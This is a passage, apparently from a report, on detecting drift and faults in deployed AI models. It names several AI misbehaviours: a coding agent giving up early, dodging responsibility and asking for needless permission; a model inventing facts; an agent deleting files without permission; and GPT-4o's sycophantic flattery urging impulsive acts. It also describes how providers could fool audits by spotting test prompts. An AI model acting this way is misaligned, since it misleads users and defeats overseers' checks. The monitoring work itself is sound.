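3. **Adjust for input drift.** If the mix of inputs has changed, the software gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new traffic. The weight for an input x is its frequency now divided by its frequency before. A classifier that learns to tell recent inputs from old ones supplies an estimate of that ratio.
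4. **Place a bet.** An imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1. Before seeing each p-value, the gambler picks a number ε from −1, 0 and 1, and the stake is then multiplied by 1 + ε × (p − 0.5). Choosing −1 makes money when p is small, choosing 1 makes money when p is large, and choosing 0 sits the round out. The full method spreads the stake over all three choices and shifts it in light of earlier results.
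5. **Raise an alarm** when the stake reaches a chosen value, c.

If nothing has changed beyond the drift that the weights allow for, p averages 0.5 and each multiplier averages 1, so the game is fair. Mathematicians call the stake in a fair game a martingale. A gambler who starts with 1 in such a game has at most a 1-in-c chance of ever holding c:

Pr(the stake ever reaches c) ≤ 1 / c

With c set at 100, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, no matter how long the monitoring lasts or how often the team checks. If the gambler chose −1 every time, a p-value of 0.02 would multiply the stake by 1.48, and twelve such p-values in a row would be enough to trigger an alarm.

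The weights are meant to prevent alarms about harmless drift. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts sepsis in a hospital that begins to see more young adults. The model was trained on plenty of data from young adults, and their risk is easier to predict, so an alarm is unnecessary. In an experiment on US medical-spending data, they changed the mix of people after the 500th case. The model's prediction ranges still contained the true value at least 90% of the time, as intended. The unweighted test raised an alarm anyway, but the weighted test did not.

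WATCH detected harmful changes faster than an earlier test from *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), which follows the model's errors directly. The comparison used three data sets with concept drift introduced, and the chance of a false alarm was set at 1% for both tests. WATCH needed 116, 190 and 173 cases on average to detect the change, against 537, 603 and 803 for the older test. The unweighted version of WATCH was about as fast, so the weights reduce unnecessary alarms without speeding up detection.

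A false-alarm guarantee that covers all future time makes a test slower to raise an alarm. Prinster and colleagues also tried a looser standard, which allows one false alarm every 20,000 cases on average. Under that standard, WATCH lost most of its advantage. It took 102, 156 and 143 cases to detect a change, compared with 111, 154 and 193 for a version of the older method built to the same standard.

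The method needs the correct output for every case it ranks, and its guarantee under input drift holds only if the estimated weights are right. Earlier versions of the paper by Prinster and colleagues also left out an assumption the theory needs, which is that a new case may depend on which cases came before it but not on their order. They report that the correction does not affect their experiments.

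That assumption is hard to defend for a chatbot, because what a user asks next often depends on the last answer. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) makes a similar objection to standard conformal methods, the family of ranking methods that includes WATCH. These methods assume that the order of the cases doesn't matter, but users adapt to earlier responses, tools create feedback loops and companies update their models. Xie recommends treating the whole interaction as the unit of analysis and using tests that allow for dependence. The experiments with WATCH used small neural networks on tables and images, so its performance on language models is still unknown.

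### Drift without loss of performance

A test can correctly detect a change in the data even when the model is working as well as ever. *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples* (Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues, 2022) describes this result in three retail datasets. The models predicted each product's average daily sales at each location over the next week. On each day in March 2022 for which they had data, the researchers compared the inputs and forecasts with those from training, and a week later they compared the forecasts with actual sales.

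For the drift test they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. To calculate it, the software finds, for every value x, the share of each data set that is at or below x, and takes the largest gap between the two shares. With N cases in each data set, the gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about:

1.36 × √(2 / N)

The smallest of the three data sets had about 332,000 combinations of product and location, so a gap of 0.0033 was enough to be statistically significant. In the largest, which had 13.5 million, the threshold was 0.0005. On 20 March, the gap for forecasts in the smallest data set was 0.065, about 20 times its threshold. Every drift test in the study was highly significant, yet forecast error remained stable throughout for all three data sets.

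With so much data, a statistically significant change is unlikely to be chance, but it may be far too small to matter. For a chatbot with millions of daily conversations, a shift of one word in the average length of a request could be highly significant and make no difference to the answers. Eck and colleagues also reported how much the two distributions overlap, a measure that does not automatically indicate a larger change as the data grow. It showed that the general shape of the distributions had barely changed.

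The study had only about a week of data for two of the three models. Performance never fell, so Eck and colleagues could not find out whether drift would have given early warning of a real decline. Their results do show that a drift alarm alone is weak evidence of harm for a team deciding whether to open an inquiry.

### Testing directly for harm

A team that cares about errors can test for a rise in errors instead of for any change in the data. The 2021 test that Prinster and colleagues used for comparison does this. The team chooses a tolerance, and the software raises an alarm only when:

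lower bound on the current error rate > upper bound on the baseline error rate + tolerance

If the baseline error rate is at most 15% and the team tolerates two more percentage points, an alarm requires good evidence that the current rate is above 17%. The bounds account for repeated checks. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies a different sequential test to the same problem and shows that larger, more harmful rises in errors are detected sooner on average.

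These tests need correct outputs, which are often late or missing. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with many synthetic ones produced by another model. The basic idea is to use the true labels to correct the synthetic ones:

estimated error rate = synthetic rate on all cases + (true rate − synthetic rate) on the checked cases

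Suppose an automatic grader finds errors in 10% of 10,000 conversations. Experts check 200 others from the same period and find errors in 13%, while the grader finds errors in 9% of the same 200. The corrected estimate of the error rate is 10% + (13% − 9%) = 14%. Zhang and colleagues put sequential bounds around this kind of estimate while guaranteeing a limit on false alarms. If the grader is poor, the bounds widen and detection slows. Experts also have to keep checking new cases, because the grader's mistakes may change with the traffic.

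Other methods need no labels after release. Some compare several models and treat growing disagreement between them as a sign that their predictions have become unreliable. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) points out that earlier methods of this kind need continued access to the training data and don't guarantee that harmless drift won't set off alarms.

Proxies can also hold steady or improve while accuracy falls. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested whether the coherence and stability of a language model's replies could warn of falling accuracy in long conversations. As accuracy fell, the replies became more alike and stayed coherent from one to the next, so an alarm triggered by a drop in those scores would not have gone off. Accuracy also fell within the first 20 turns, even when the tasks got no harder, so the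 decline began before any detector had collected a baseline.

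## Detecting changes in a model from outside the company that runs it

Many businesses and researchers rely on a language model that another company runs. They use it through an API, which takes a request and returns text. They can time the reply, count its tokens and keep logs of their own work, but they can't see the weights, the hardware or any instructions the company adds. They can often show that the outputs have changed, but seldom which part of the deployed system changed.

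Some interfaces return more than text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) tested 710 working endpoints, each one provider's interface to one model, and found that 164 returned the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. OpenAI also returns a "system fingerprint", which customers can log to help track changes behind the interface, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026).

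Outside testers can't rely on a model's name to tell them whether the model has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed some test prompts to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and that even professional testers couldn't readily tell which model was answering.

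### The 2023 study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The best-known outside comparison is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). OpenAI offered dated versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from March and June 2023, and the paper compared all four on mathematics, sensitive questions, opinion surveys, questions that need several facts, programming, a medical exam and visual puzzles. The mathematical tasks were to decide whether a number was prime or composite and to count the "happy" numbers in a short interval (a number is happy if repeatedly summing the squares of its digits ends at 1).

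| Accuracy | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Counting happy numbers | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |

Between March and June, GPT-4 got worse at some tasks but better at others, such as questions that need several facts. The prompt for the prime-number questions asked the model to think step by step. In March GPT-4 wrote out its steps, and its replies averaged 638 characters. In June it mostly answered with only a yes or no, and the average fell to four characters. Asking for steps raised its accuracy by 24 points in March and made almost no difference in June.

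The first version of the study tested the models on 500 prime numbers. In AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also tested 500 composite numbers. They found that GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" in March and "composite" in June, while GPT-3.5 had switched the other way. Because the original test contained only primes, GPT-4's change of default answer looked like a collapse in ability. They also noticed that the March version of GPT-4 usually listed the factors it should try, then answered without doing the division.

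Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, and the table shows the results of this revised test. A model that always gives the same answer would score 50%, which is about what GPT-4 scored in June. The 84% score in March does not necessarily contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, because the two groups chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor used numbers with no factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 82% of which are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. A model that checked only for those three factors and otherwise answered "prime" would score about 91%.

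GPT-4's behaviour did change, and it got worse on this prompt, but that doesn't show that the model lost an ability. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model acquires its capabilities in a long and expensive first stage of training, which companies don't repeat. Cheaper fine-tuning, which they do regularly, affects which capabilities the model displays. To show that the ability was gone, someone would have had to try other prompts on the June version and find that they failed too. The programming result had a similar weakness. The first version of the study counted code as a failure if the model had put ordinary text around it, and didn't check whether the code was correct. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

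Customers may not care about the distinction. If an application depends on a prompt that has stopped working, it breaks either way.

The study also measured how often the same version gave a different answer when asked the same question again, a check that later work often lacks. The rates were 2.8% and 7.0%, whereas 67.6% of GPT-4's answers about happy numbers changed between March and June. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reviews this study and several later ones on drift, and notes that none reports the smallest change its method could have detected.

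### Different outputs from the same weights

Even at temperature zero, a model can give different replies to the same request because rounding errors can vary with the hardware and batch size, which an outside tester doesn't control.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) measured how much a model's results can vary with hardware and batch size when its weights stay the same. The study ran four small open models at temperature zero in 12 set-ups, combining two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and three batch sizes. With numbers stored in a common 16-bit format, one reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the set-ups. On MATH500, a larger test, the standard deviation was 1 point. The length of the model's answers to the same competition problem typically varied by about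 9,000 tokens. With 32-bit numbers, the variation on the competition problems disappeared.

A customer who sees longer answers and a lower score on a small test could therefore be looking at new hardware.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Since single answers vary, testers compare collections of them. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as a two-sample test. The tester collects replies to the same prompts from a trusted copy of the model and from the interface, and asks whether both sets could have come from one distribution. It works as follows:

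1. For each pair of replies to a prompt, the software counts the positions at which both have the same character or token.
2. It averages this similarity within the reference replies, within the interface's replies, and between the two sets.
3. It combines the averages into a distance:

   distance = similarity within reference + similarity within interface − 2 × similarity between them

4. It shuffles the replies between the two sets many times and recalculates the distance. If few shuffles give a distance as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

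Suppose two reference replies agree at 30% of positions on average, two interface replies agree at 34%, and a reference reply and an interface reply agree at 25%. The distance is 0.30 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.14. If both sets came from the same distribution, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test detected a median of 77.4% of deliberate changes, such as storing the weights with fewer digits or adding a hidden watermark to the text. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

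The researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 gave outputs that differed from those of Meta's published weights. To make false alarms less likely, they counted an endpoint as different only if it failed the test against both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions. Each audit cost a dollar or less. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the providers tested, and all of its endpoints passed. The team did not share the work with any provider before publication.

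A difference in text isn't necessarily a loss of quality. On programming problems, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gap. Some pairs were far apart because both were wrong in different ways.

A tester who can run the reference model locally can also use its probabilities. For each prompt, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses one reply from the interface and, as *DiFR* (2025) describes it, about 100 from the local copy. It then ranks the interface's reply among the local replies by its probability under the local model. If the models match, every rank is equally likely.

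Nobody outside the company has a reference copy of a closed model such as GPT or Claude. The only substitute is a set of earlier replies from the same interface, which a customer who starts collecting after a problem begins won't have.

### Cheaper tests for frequent checks

An audit that costs a dollar becomes expensive when it runs every hour. Chauvin and colleagues' logprob tracking method cuts the cost by sending only the letter "x" and asking for one token, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. The log probabilities vary from request to request, so the software averages each token's value over several requests. It then takes the mean absolute difference between the averages from two periods and tests it by shuffling, as before. The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning, because training on even one example usually alters all the weights slightly.

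Most interfaces don't supply probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that instead uses near-ties between tokens, which cause problems elsewhere. The software sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. On such a "border input", two tokens are almost equally likely, so a tiny change to the model can make it choose the same one every time. The software sends the same prompts again later and checks whether the mix of answers has changed. The team found at least one border input on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints.

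The table shows how well each method distinguished altered models from unaltered ones. The score, AUC, is the probability that the method rates an altered model as more suspicious than an unaltered one; guessing gives 0.5. The border-input figures come from a separate experiment with a slightly different set of models.

| Method | What the tester reads | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
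| 100 algebra questions | Multiple-choice answers | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | Replies of up to 50 tokens | 0.67 | $146 |
| Border inputs | First token | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| Logprob tracking | Probabilities of the first token | 0.92 | $0.14 |

A test this sensitive needs a high alarm threshold to avoid constant alarms. When the logprob team monitored 189 live endpoints for over four months, they reported a change only if the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They still found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

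Confirming these changes was harder. The researchers wrote to some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Fireworks and xAI did not reply. In one case the probabilities had stayed the same while the tokens attached to them changed, probably because someone had altered the software that converts numbers into text.

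The border-input study followed 53 endpoints for 23 days and counted only shifts that lasted at least four days. This minimum helps exclude chance results, since three draws between two equally likely tokens will all give the same token a quarter of the time. The study found eight changes, one of which matched a public notice from Together AI that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

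### Same model, different settings

The cheap tests can't distinguish a new model from a change in the setup around it. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the problem can be in a study of relays, companies that resell access to other firms' models and could save money by secretly substituting a cheaper one. The paper's test asks a model to pick from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. Models pick some options more often than others, so 50 answers to each of five questions make a usable fingerprint. An audit costs between a third of a cent and five cents.

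Across 16 current models, the test distinguished nearly every substitute from the real model. For the four models examined most closely, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct. But only one comparison in 16 involved an honest relay, so even a false-alarm rate of 8% would be consistent with that figure.

The researchers then kept the right model and changed its settings. When answers had to follow a particular style or format, the test rejected DeepSeek Flash at least 99% of the time. GPT-6 Sol failed every audit under the larger changes, which included adding a long, neutral passage to the context. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was steadier, passing at least 69% of audits after minor changes such as a neutral system prompt. A failed audit is therefore good evidence that the deployed system differs from the reference in some way, but it is weak evidence of fraud.

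Passing a test doesn't prove that a provider always runs the advertised model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how providers might recognize test questions and send only those to the advertised model, or mix its answers with a substitute's to make the substitution harder to detect. Testers can make their questions look like ordinary traffic, but short, odd prompts such as "x" are easy to spot.

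### Public trackers

Some outsiders check whether a model still does its job, which identity tests don't measure, by running a benchmark every day and publishing the results. MarginLab, a group with no ties to the model companies, runs Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on 50 software tasks a day. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* quotes MarginLab's aim as detecting statistically significant declines, and traces the project to Anthropic's September 2025 report of faults that had degraded Claude.

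Marginlab's tracker runs Claude Code on 50 tasks a day, which is enough to detect only large changes. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a day's pass rate has to move by about 13.8 points to count as significant. The threshold is 4.8 points for a week's 350 tasks and 2.3 points for 1,400 tasks. Even a real fall of 4.8 points would reach the weekly threshold only about half the time. The tracker always uses the newest release of Claude Code, as most customers would, so a fall could come from either the application or the model.

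Cost keeps the samples small. An earlier project, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day and shut down after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

### The Claude Code dispute of spring 2026

In early April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, who directs AMD's AI group, complained on the software site GitHub that Claude Code had become unusable for complex engineering. Laurenzo supported the complaint with an analysis of 6,852 sessions containing 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of the model's "thinking", the reasoning it writes before acting (Artificial Intelligence Pulse, 2026).

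In the logs, the average number of times the agent read code before making an edit fell from 6.6 to 2, according to Claw Times. Laurenzo's team also used a script to detect when the agent gave up early, avoided responsibility or asked for needless permission. It found no cases before 8 March and about ten a day afterwards, TechRadar reported. These are counts of actions, so they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the answers. But they come from one team's work, which Laurenzo described as very consistent. An outsider would want to check whether the projects had become harder and whether the same script had run throughout.

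Laurenzo's explanation was that Claude had begun to think less, but the evidence for that was much weaker. The share of thinking that users could see fell from 100% on 4 March to zero on 12 March, dropping below half on 8 March, the day the quality problems appeared. But thinking may still take place when users can't see it. Once it was hidden, nobody outside Anthropic could measure its length, and the figures for its depth were estimates. Those estimates had started to fall before any thinking was hidden, which fits Laurenzo's explanation but makes the hiding a less likely cause.

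Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on Hacker News that the change only removed thinking from the display and affected neither the thinking nor the budget for it. If so, the match in dates was a coincidence or both events had some other cause. Customers had no way to check his statement, but they were right that something was wrong. Anthropic later found faults, including a bug that kept discarding Claude's earlier reasoning.

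BridgeMind, which runs a test called BridgeBench, added to the suspicion that month by announcing that Claude Opus 4.6 had fallen from second to tenth place for accuracy on its hallucination test, scoring 68.3% instead of 83.3%. It called the model "nerfed", gaming slang for deliberately weakened. BeInCrypto quotes the computer scientist Paul Calcraft as calling the claim "incredibly bad science". He objected that the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. Results on the six tasks included in both runs had barely changed, according to Blockport's *BridgeBench Claim Claude Opus 4.6 ‘Nerfed’ Criticized*. If those six had still averaged 83.3%, an average of about 65% on the 24 new tasks would account for the entire fall. The comparison did not support the idea that Anthropic had weakened the model, but six tasks are far too few to rule out a real decline.

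Better evidence came from combining a customer's complaint with Anthropic's records. After one user supplied the identifiers of five sessions, Cherny read the transcripts and confirmed that every request had been set to high effort. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number and a list of software packages, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suspected a feature called adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how much to reason on each turn, and said the team was still investigating. Five sessions chosen by a dissatisfied user can't show how common the problem was. Cherny also suggested a setting that forces a fixed reasoning budget, so customers could run the same tasks with and without it and see whether Claude stopped inventing facts.

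## Signals that should prompt a deeper investigation

A company that receives complaints like those about Claude Code has to decide whether they justify a deeper investigation. Complaints are one kind of signal. A signal is any observation suggesting that a model's behaviour has changed or caused harm. A trigger is a condition, preferably written down in advance, under which a deeper investigation begins. These investigations are expensive, so most signals shouldn't lead to one.

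OpenAI investigated its coding agent, Codex, in October 2025 after users increasingly complained that it had got worse. According to *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), the company assigned some of its best engineers to the problem full time, although neither the staff's own use of Codex nor the main product metrics showed anything wrong. The engineers sorted through more than 100 user reports a day and removed over 60 internal software switches to make the system simpler to study. One squad spent a working week solely on proposing and testing possible causes. The investigation found several smaller faults rather than a single large one.

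### From signal to inquiry

Participants in the NIST workshops told Rao and colleagues that it was unclear what a company should do once it had found an anomaly. For the assistant whose satisfaction rate fell from 86% to 78%, a reasonable procedure would have five steps:

1. **Check the measurement.** Someone confirms that the grader, the sampling and the logging were the same in both months.
2. **Confirm the change.** The team scores a fresh sample of conversations. It shouldn't reuse the sample that raised the alarm, because an extreme reading is more likely than an ordinary one to owe something to bad luck.
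3. **Assess severity and spread.** Reviewers read some of the worst answers. They find out how many people received answers like these, and whether the problem is confined to one product, language or type of customer.
4. **Preserve the evidence.** Engineers save the affected requests and answers, along with the model version, the system prompt, the tool results and the server that handled each request. Companies often delete logs on a schedule, and a rollback takes the faulty version out of service.
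5. **Assign an investigator.** One named person gets access to the records, the authority to ask other teams to hold back changes, and a date to report.

The order can change in an emergency. If an assistant has encouraged a user to commit suicide, the company should save the evidence and contain the harm immediately, and look into the grader later.

### The comparison with drug safety

Medicine regulators have a more developed version of this procedure. Once a drug is on sale, doctors and patients report suspected side effects, many of which have another cause, such as the illness itself. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) defines a signal as information suggesting a new link between a drug and an event, or a new aspect of a known link, that is likely enough to justify checking. The agency's *Signal management* adds that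 a signal doesn't by itself mean the drug caused the event.

| Stage | What drug regulators do | Equivalent for a deployed AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Search reports, studies and the scientific literature for possible new risks | Collect alarms, complaints and staff concerns |
| Validation | Remove duplicate reports, check whether the risk is already known and judge the strength of the evidence | Check the measurement and confirm the change |
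| Confirmation | A designated expert or country decides within 30 days whether the EU's drug safety committee should examine the signal | A senior engineer decides whether to go further |
| Prioritisation | The committee weighs how serious the harm is and how many patients take the drug | Assess severity and spread |
| Assessment | The committee reviews all the available evidence on whether the drug is responsible | Carry out a causal evaluation |
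| Recommendation | The committee calls for a new warning, a restriction, more data or no action | Roll back, repair, keep watching or close the case |

AI companies could copy several details. Under the guideline, organisations should keep an audit trail of each analysis and decision, with dates and reasons. The guideline allows protective measures before the formal assessment is over. When an assessment fails to establish a causal link, the agency calls the signal "refuted" at that point in time, but later evidence can reopen the question. Companies must also report the most serious problems within three working days through an urgent route, which the agency asks them not to overload with less urgent information.

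Drug safety monitoring is a poor analogy for AI monitoring here because a drug stays the same, while an AI system may change several times a week. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017), most routine screening looks for links between drugs and side effects that are assumed to be constant over time. An AI company is usually looking for a recent change. The nearest equivalent in medicine is a manufacturing fault, and the addendum says there has been only limited research on how well methods detect such sudden changes.

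Drug regulation also moves much more slowly. A faulty chatbot update can reach hundreds of millions of people in two days, while the 2017 guideline recommends checking the EU's database of suspected drug reactions at least every six months, and more often for some newer drugs. The agency has not yet updated the guideline to reflect a 2025 regulation that changed companies' monitoring duties.

AI companies have better data than drug regulators in some respects. A regulator hears only about the reactions that somebody reports, while an AI company can log and count every request. Regulators give weight to cases where a reaction stopped when the patient came off the drug and returned when the patient resumed it, but they can't ethically arrange many of these. An engineer can run the same kind of test repeatedly by switching a suspect component off and on.

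Drug regulators pool reports about many companies' products in a standard vocabulary, so they can tell whether a complaint is unusually common for one drug. An outside committee then judges the evidence. An AI company mostly sees complaints about its own products and decides for itself whether to investigate them, unless a law requires an inquiry.

### When an inquiry is worth its cost

An inquiry is worth opening when:

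probability of a real fault × harm the inquiry would avoid > cost of the inquiry

To estimate the probability, a company needs to know how often faults occur and how often the signal appears with and without one. Suppose that 5% of weeks contain a serious fault, and that complaints exceed a certain level in 60% of faulty weeks and 10% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 weeks, 50 are faulty and 30 of those show the signal. The other 950 are sound, and 95 of those show it too. The probability of a fault in a week with the signal is therefore:

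30 / (30 + 95) = 24%

Now suppose that the score on a fixed test set also drops, and that this second signal is just as reliable as the first and independent of it. It will appear in 60% of the 30 faulty weeks, which is 18, and in 10% of the 95 sound weeks, which is 9.5. The probability rises to:

18 / (18 + 9.5) = 65%

If an inquiry costs $40,000 in staff time and would avoid $200,000 of harm when there is a fault, it is worth opening when the probability of a fault is above 20%. In an ordinary week the probability is 5%, so the company shouldn't investigate, but one signal is just enough to justify an inquiry.

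An investigation usually prevents much less than the total harm a fault causes. It can't undo damage already done, and it prevents little if next week's release will replace the faulty component anyway or if the investigation is unlikely to find the cause. Rerunning a test set may take an hour, which is worthwhile at a far lower probability of a fault than a week of several engineers' time, so companies can start with quick checks and do more as the evidence builds.

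The result depends heavily on how often the signal appears when nothing is wrong. If complaints exceed the limit in 30% of those weeks instead of 10%, one signal raises the probability of a problem to only 9.5%, and the inquiry is no longer worth its cost. Few companies will know this rate unless they keep a record of past alarms and how each one turned out.

### Which signals are enough on their own

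By this rule, a signal can justify an inquiry alone if it seldom appears when nothing is wrong, or if the possible harm is very large. Applied to seven common kinds of signal, it gives roughly these answers:

| Signal | Enough alone? | What to establish first |
|---|---|---|
| A lasting shift in a metric | Yes, if it is large enough to matter | That the measurement itself has not changed |
| A fall confined to one group or product | Usually not | That the fall also appears in fresh data |
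| Similar complaints from unconnected users | Yes, if they are specific | That the users did not get the idea from one another |
| Good metrics but uneasy experts | Enough to delay a launch and run a targeted test | What exactly troubles the experts |
| A new kind of behaviour | Yes | That it really happened |
| One severe incident | Yes | That it really happened |
| A problem that starts soon after a release | No | That some other signal points the same way |

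**Lasting shifts.** A shift that persists is less likely to be due to chance, but waiting to see whether it persists allows harm to continue. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company could not at first distinguish complaints about Claude in early August from normal variation in user feedback. By late August the complaints had persisted and become more frequent, so the company opened an investigation, which found three infrastructure bugs. The first had been affecting users since 5 August.

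**Concentration.** That first bug sent some requests to the wrong servers. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in early August and 16% in the worst hour at the end of the month. Later requests in an affected conversation were likely to go to the same wrong server, so some people had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing.

An average can hide a fault like this. If satisfaction falls by 40 points among 2% of users, the overall rate falls by only 0.8 points, which is less than the ordinary daily variation in a sample of 300 conversations. Tracking groups separately can reveal the fall, but it adds false alarms, as tracking more metrics does. In drug safety, the European Medicines Agency's addendum reports that analysing subgroups finds more true side effects with fewer false alarms in large international databases, but may not help in small ones. A team that finds a fall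 in one group should check whether it also appears in that group's next few hundred conversations. If the team had already decided to watch that group, for example because a release affected only those users, the first result deserves more weight.

**Similar complaints.** Users may notice faults that a company's own tests miss. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that at first, neither staff use nor the company's evaluations reproduced the problems users had reported in March and April 2026. Three changes had affected different parts of the traffic at different times, so the overall effect looked like broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic says that users who sent specific, reproducible examples made it possible to find the causes. Ten unconnected users who describe the same error in the same situation give investigators something to test, while "Claude got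 worse" is weak evidence even if a thousand people say it.

**New kinds of behaviour.** In late August 2025, some people who wrote to Claude in English got replies with Thai or Chinese characters in the middle. Users of Codex reported something similar that autumn, and Tibo traced it to a bug thought to have affected less than 0.25% of sessions. A signal like this can be strong evidence even though few faults produce it. If it appears in only 5% of faulty weeks but in 0.1% of sound ones, a single appearance raises the probability of a fault from the same 5% prior to 72%, more than the two ordinary signals did together.

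**Severe incidents.** The European Medicines Agency keeps a list of "designated medical events", which are inherently serious and often caused by medicines. Regulators look closely at reports of these events regardless of the statistics. An AI company could draw up a similar list, including incidents such as an agent deleting a customer's files without permission or a chatbot revealing one user's data to another. If there is a 2% chance that such an incident comes from a fault that would later cause $10 million of avoidable harm, the expected benefit of an inquiry is $200,000.

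The list has to be short because, according to the agency's addendum, giving priority to every report that mentions a death may produce many false signals. One incident also can't show that anything has changed. The system may have behaved this way at a low rate since its release, so the investigator needs to look beyond recent changes.

**Timing.** The timing of a problem is better evidence of its cause at companies that rarely change anything, and few AI companies fit that description. If a company releases something only once every 60 days, an unrelated problem has a 5% chance of starting in the three days after a release, but with a release every two days, every problem starts within two days of one. Timing still helps investigators choose what to examine first, provided they have a full list of changes. When complaints about Claude jumped on 29 August 2025, Anthropic did not immediately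 connect them with a routine change that day to how it spread requests across its servers, which had sharply increased the number of requests going to the wrong servers.

### Publicity and dependent complaints

The rise from 24% to 65% depends on the second signal being independent of the first. If a widely shared post prompts a thousand complaints, the company may learn little from them beyond what it learned from the post.

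Even partial dependence between signals weakens the evidence. Suppose journalists read the complaints, so that once complaints have risen, critical press coverage follows in 80% of faulty weeks and 50% of sound ones. Of the 30 faulty weeks with increased complaints, 24 also have critical coverage, as do 47.5 of the 95 sound weeks. The coverage raises the probability of a fault from 24% to only 34%.

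Publicity can greatly increase the number of side effects people report. In 2017, New Zealand's government drug-buying agency moved 45,000 patients to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, counted the suspected side effects reported to the national monitoring centre. The centre received an average of 6 reports a month before any media coverage, 25.5 during the period of newspaper coverage, and 79 while television news was running stories about the switch.

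The content of the reports changed too. The bulletins mentioned suicidal thoughts, and reports of suicidal thoughts rose from 0.4 a month before any coverage to 24 a month. Similar details in separate complaints are normally evidence of a common cause, but after a news story, the coverage itself may have caused the similarity.

MacKrill and colleagues attribute the increase to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect harm are more likely to experience symptoms or blame the drug for symptoms they would have had anyway. But the coverage could also have prompted patients with real reactions to report them for the first time, and MacKrill and colleagues themselves cite estimates that national databases capture fewer than 10% of drug reactions. Researchers also disagree about an earlier New Zealand case, in which reports rose sharply after the formula of a thyroid medicine changed. Dew et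 al. dispute that media attention and mistrust of the state's drug-funding agencies caused the rise.

Publicised complaints can still be right, as those about Claude were in spring 2026. Nolan (2026) covered them for Fortune in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, nine days before Anthropic published the causes.

A company can reduce the problem by separately counting complaints that arrived before the first prominent post, and by treating repeated accounts of one example as a single report. It can also ask for session identifiers and read the transcripts. A fixed test set is especially useful here because news coverage can't affect the model's score on it.

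The European Medicines Agency's addendum suggests another check: looking at the share of reports that mention a particular problem instead of the total number. General publicity about a product tends to increase complaints of all kinds, so it affects the share less. The check won't help if the publicity is about one specific problem, as it was with suicidal thoughts in New Zealand.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy case

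In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered and agreed with users too much. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks. The updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, which OpenAI recognised as a possible risk to mental health.

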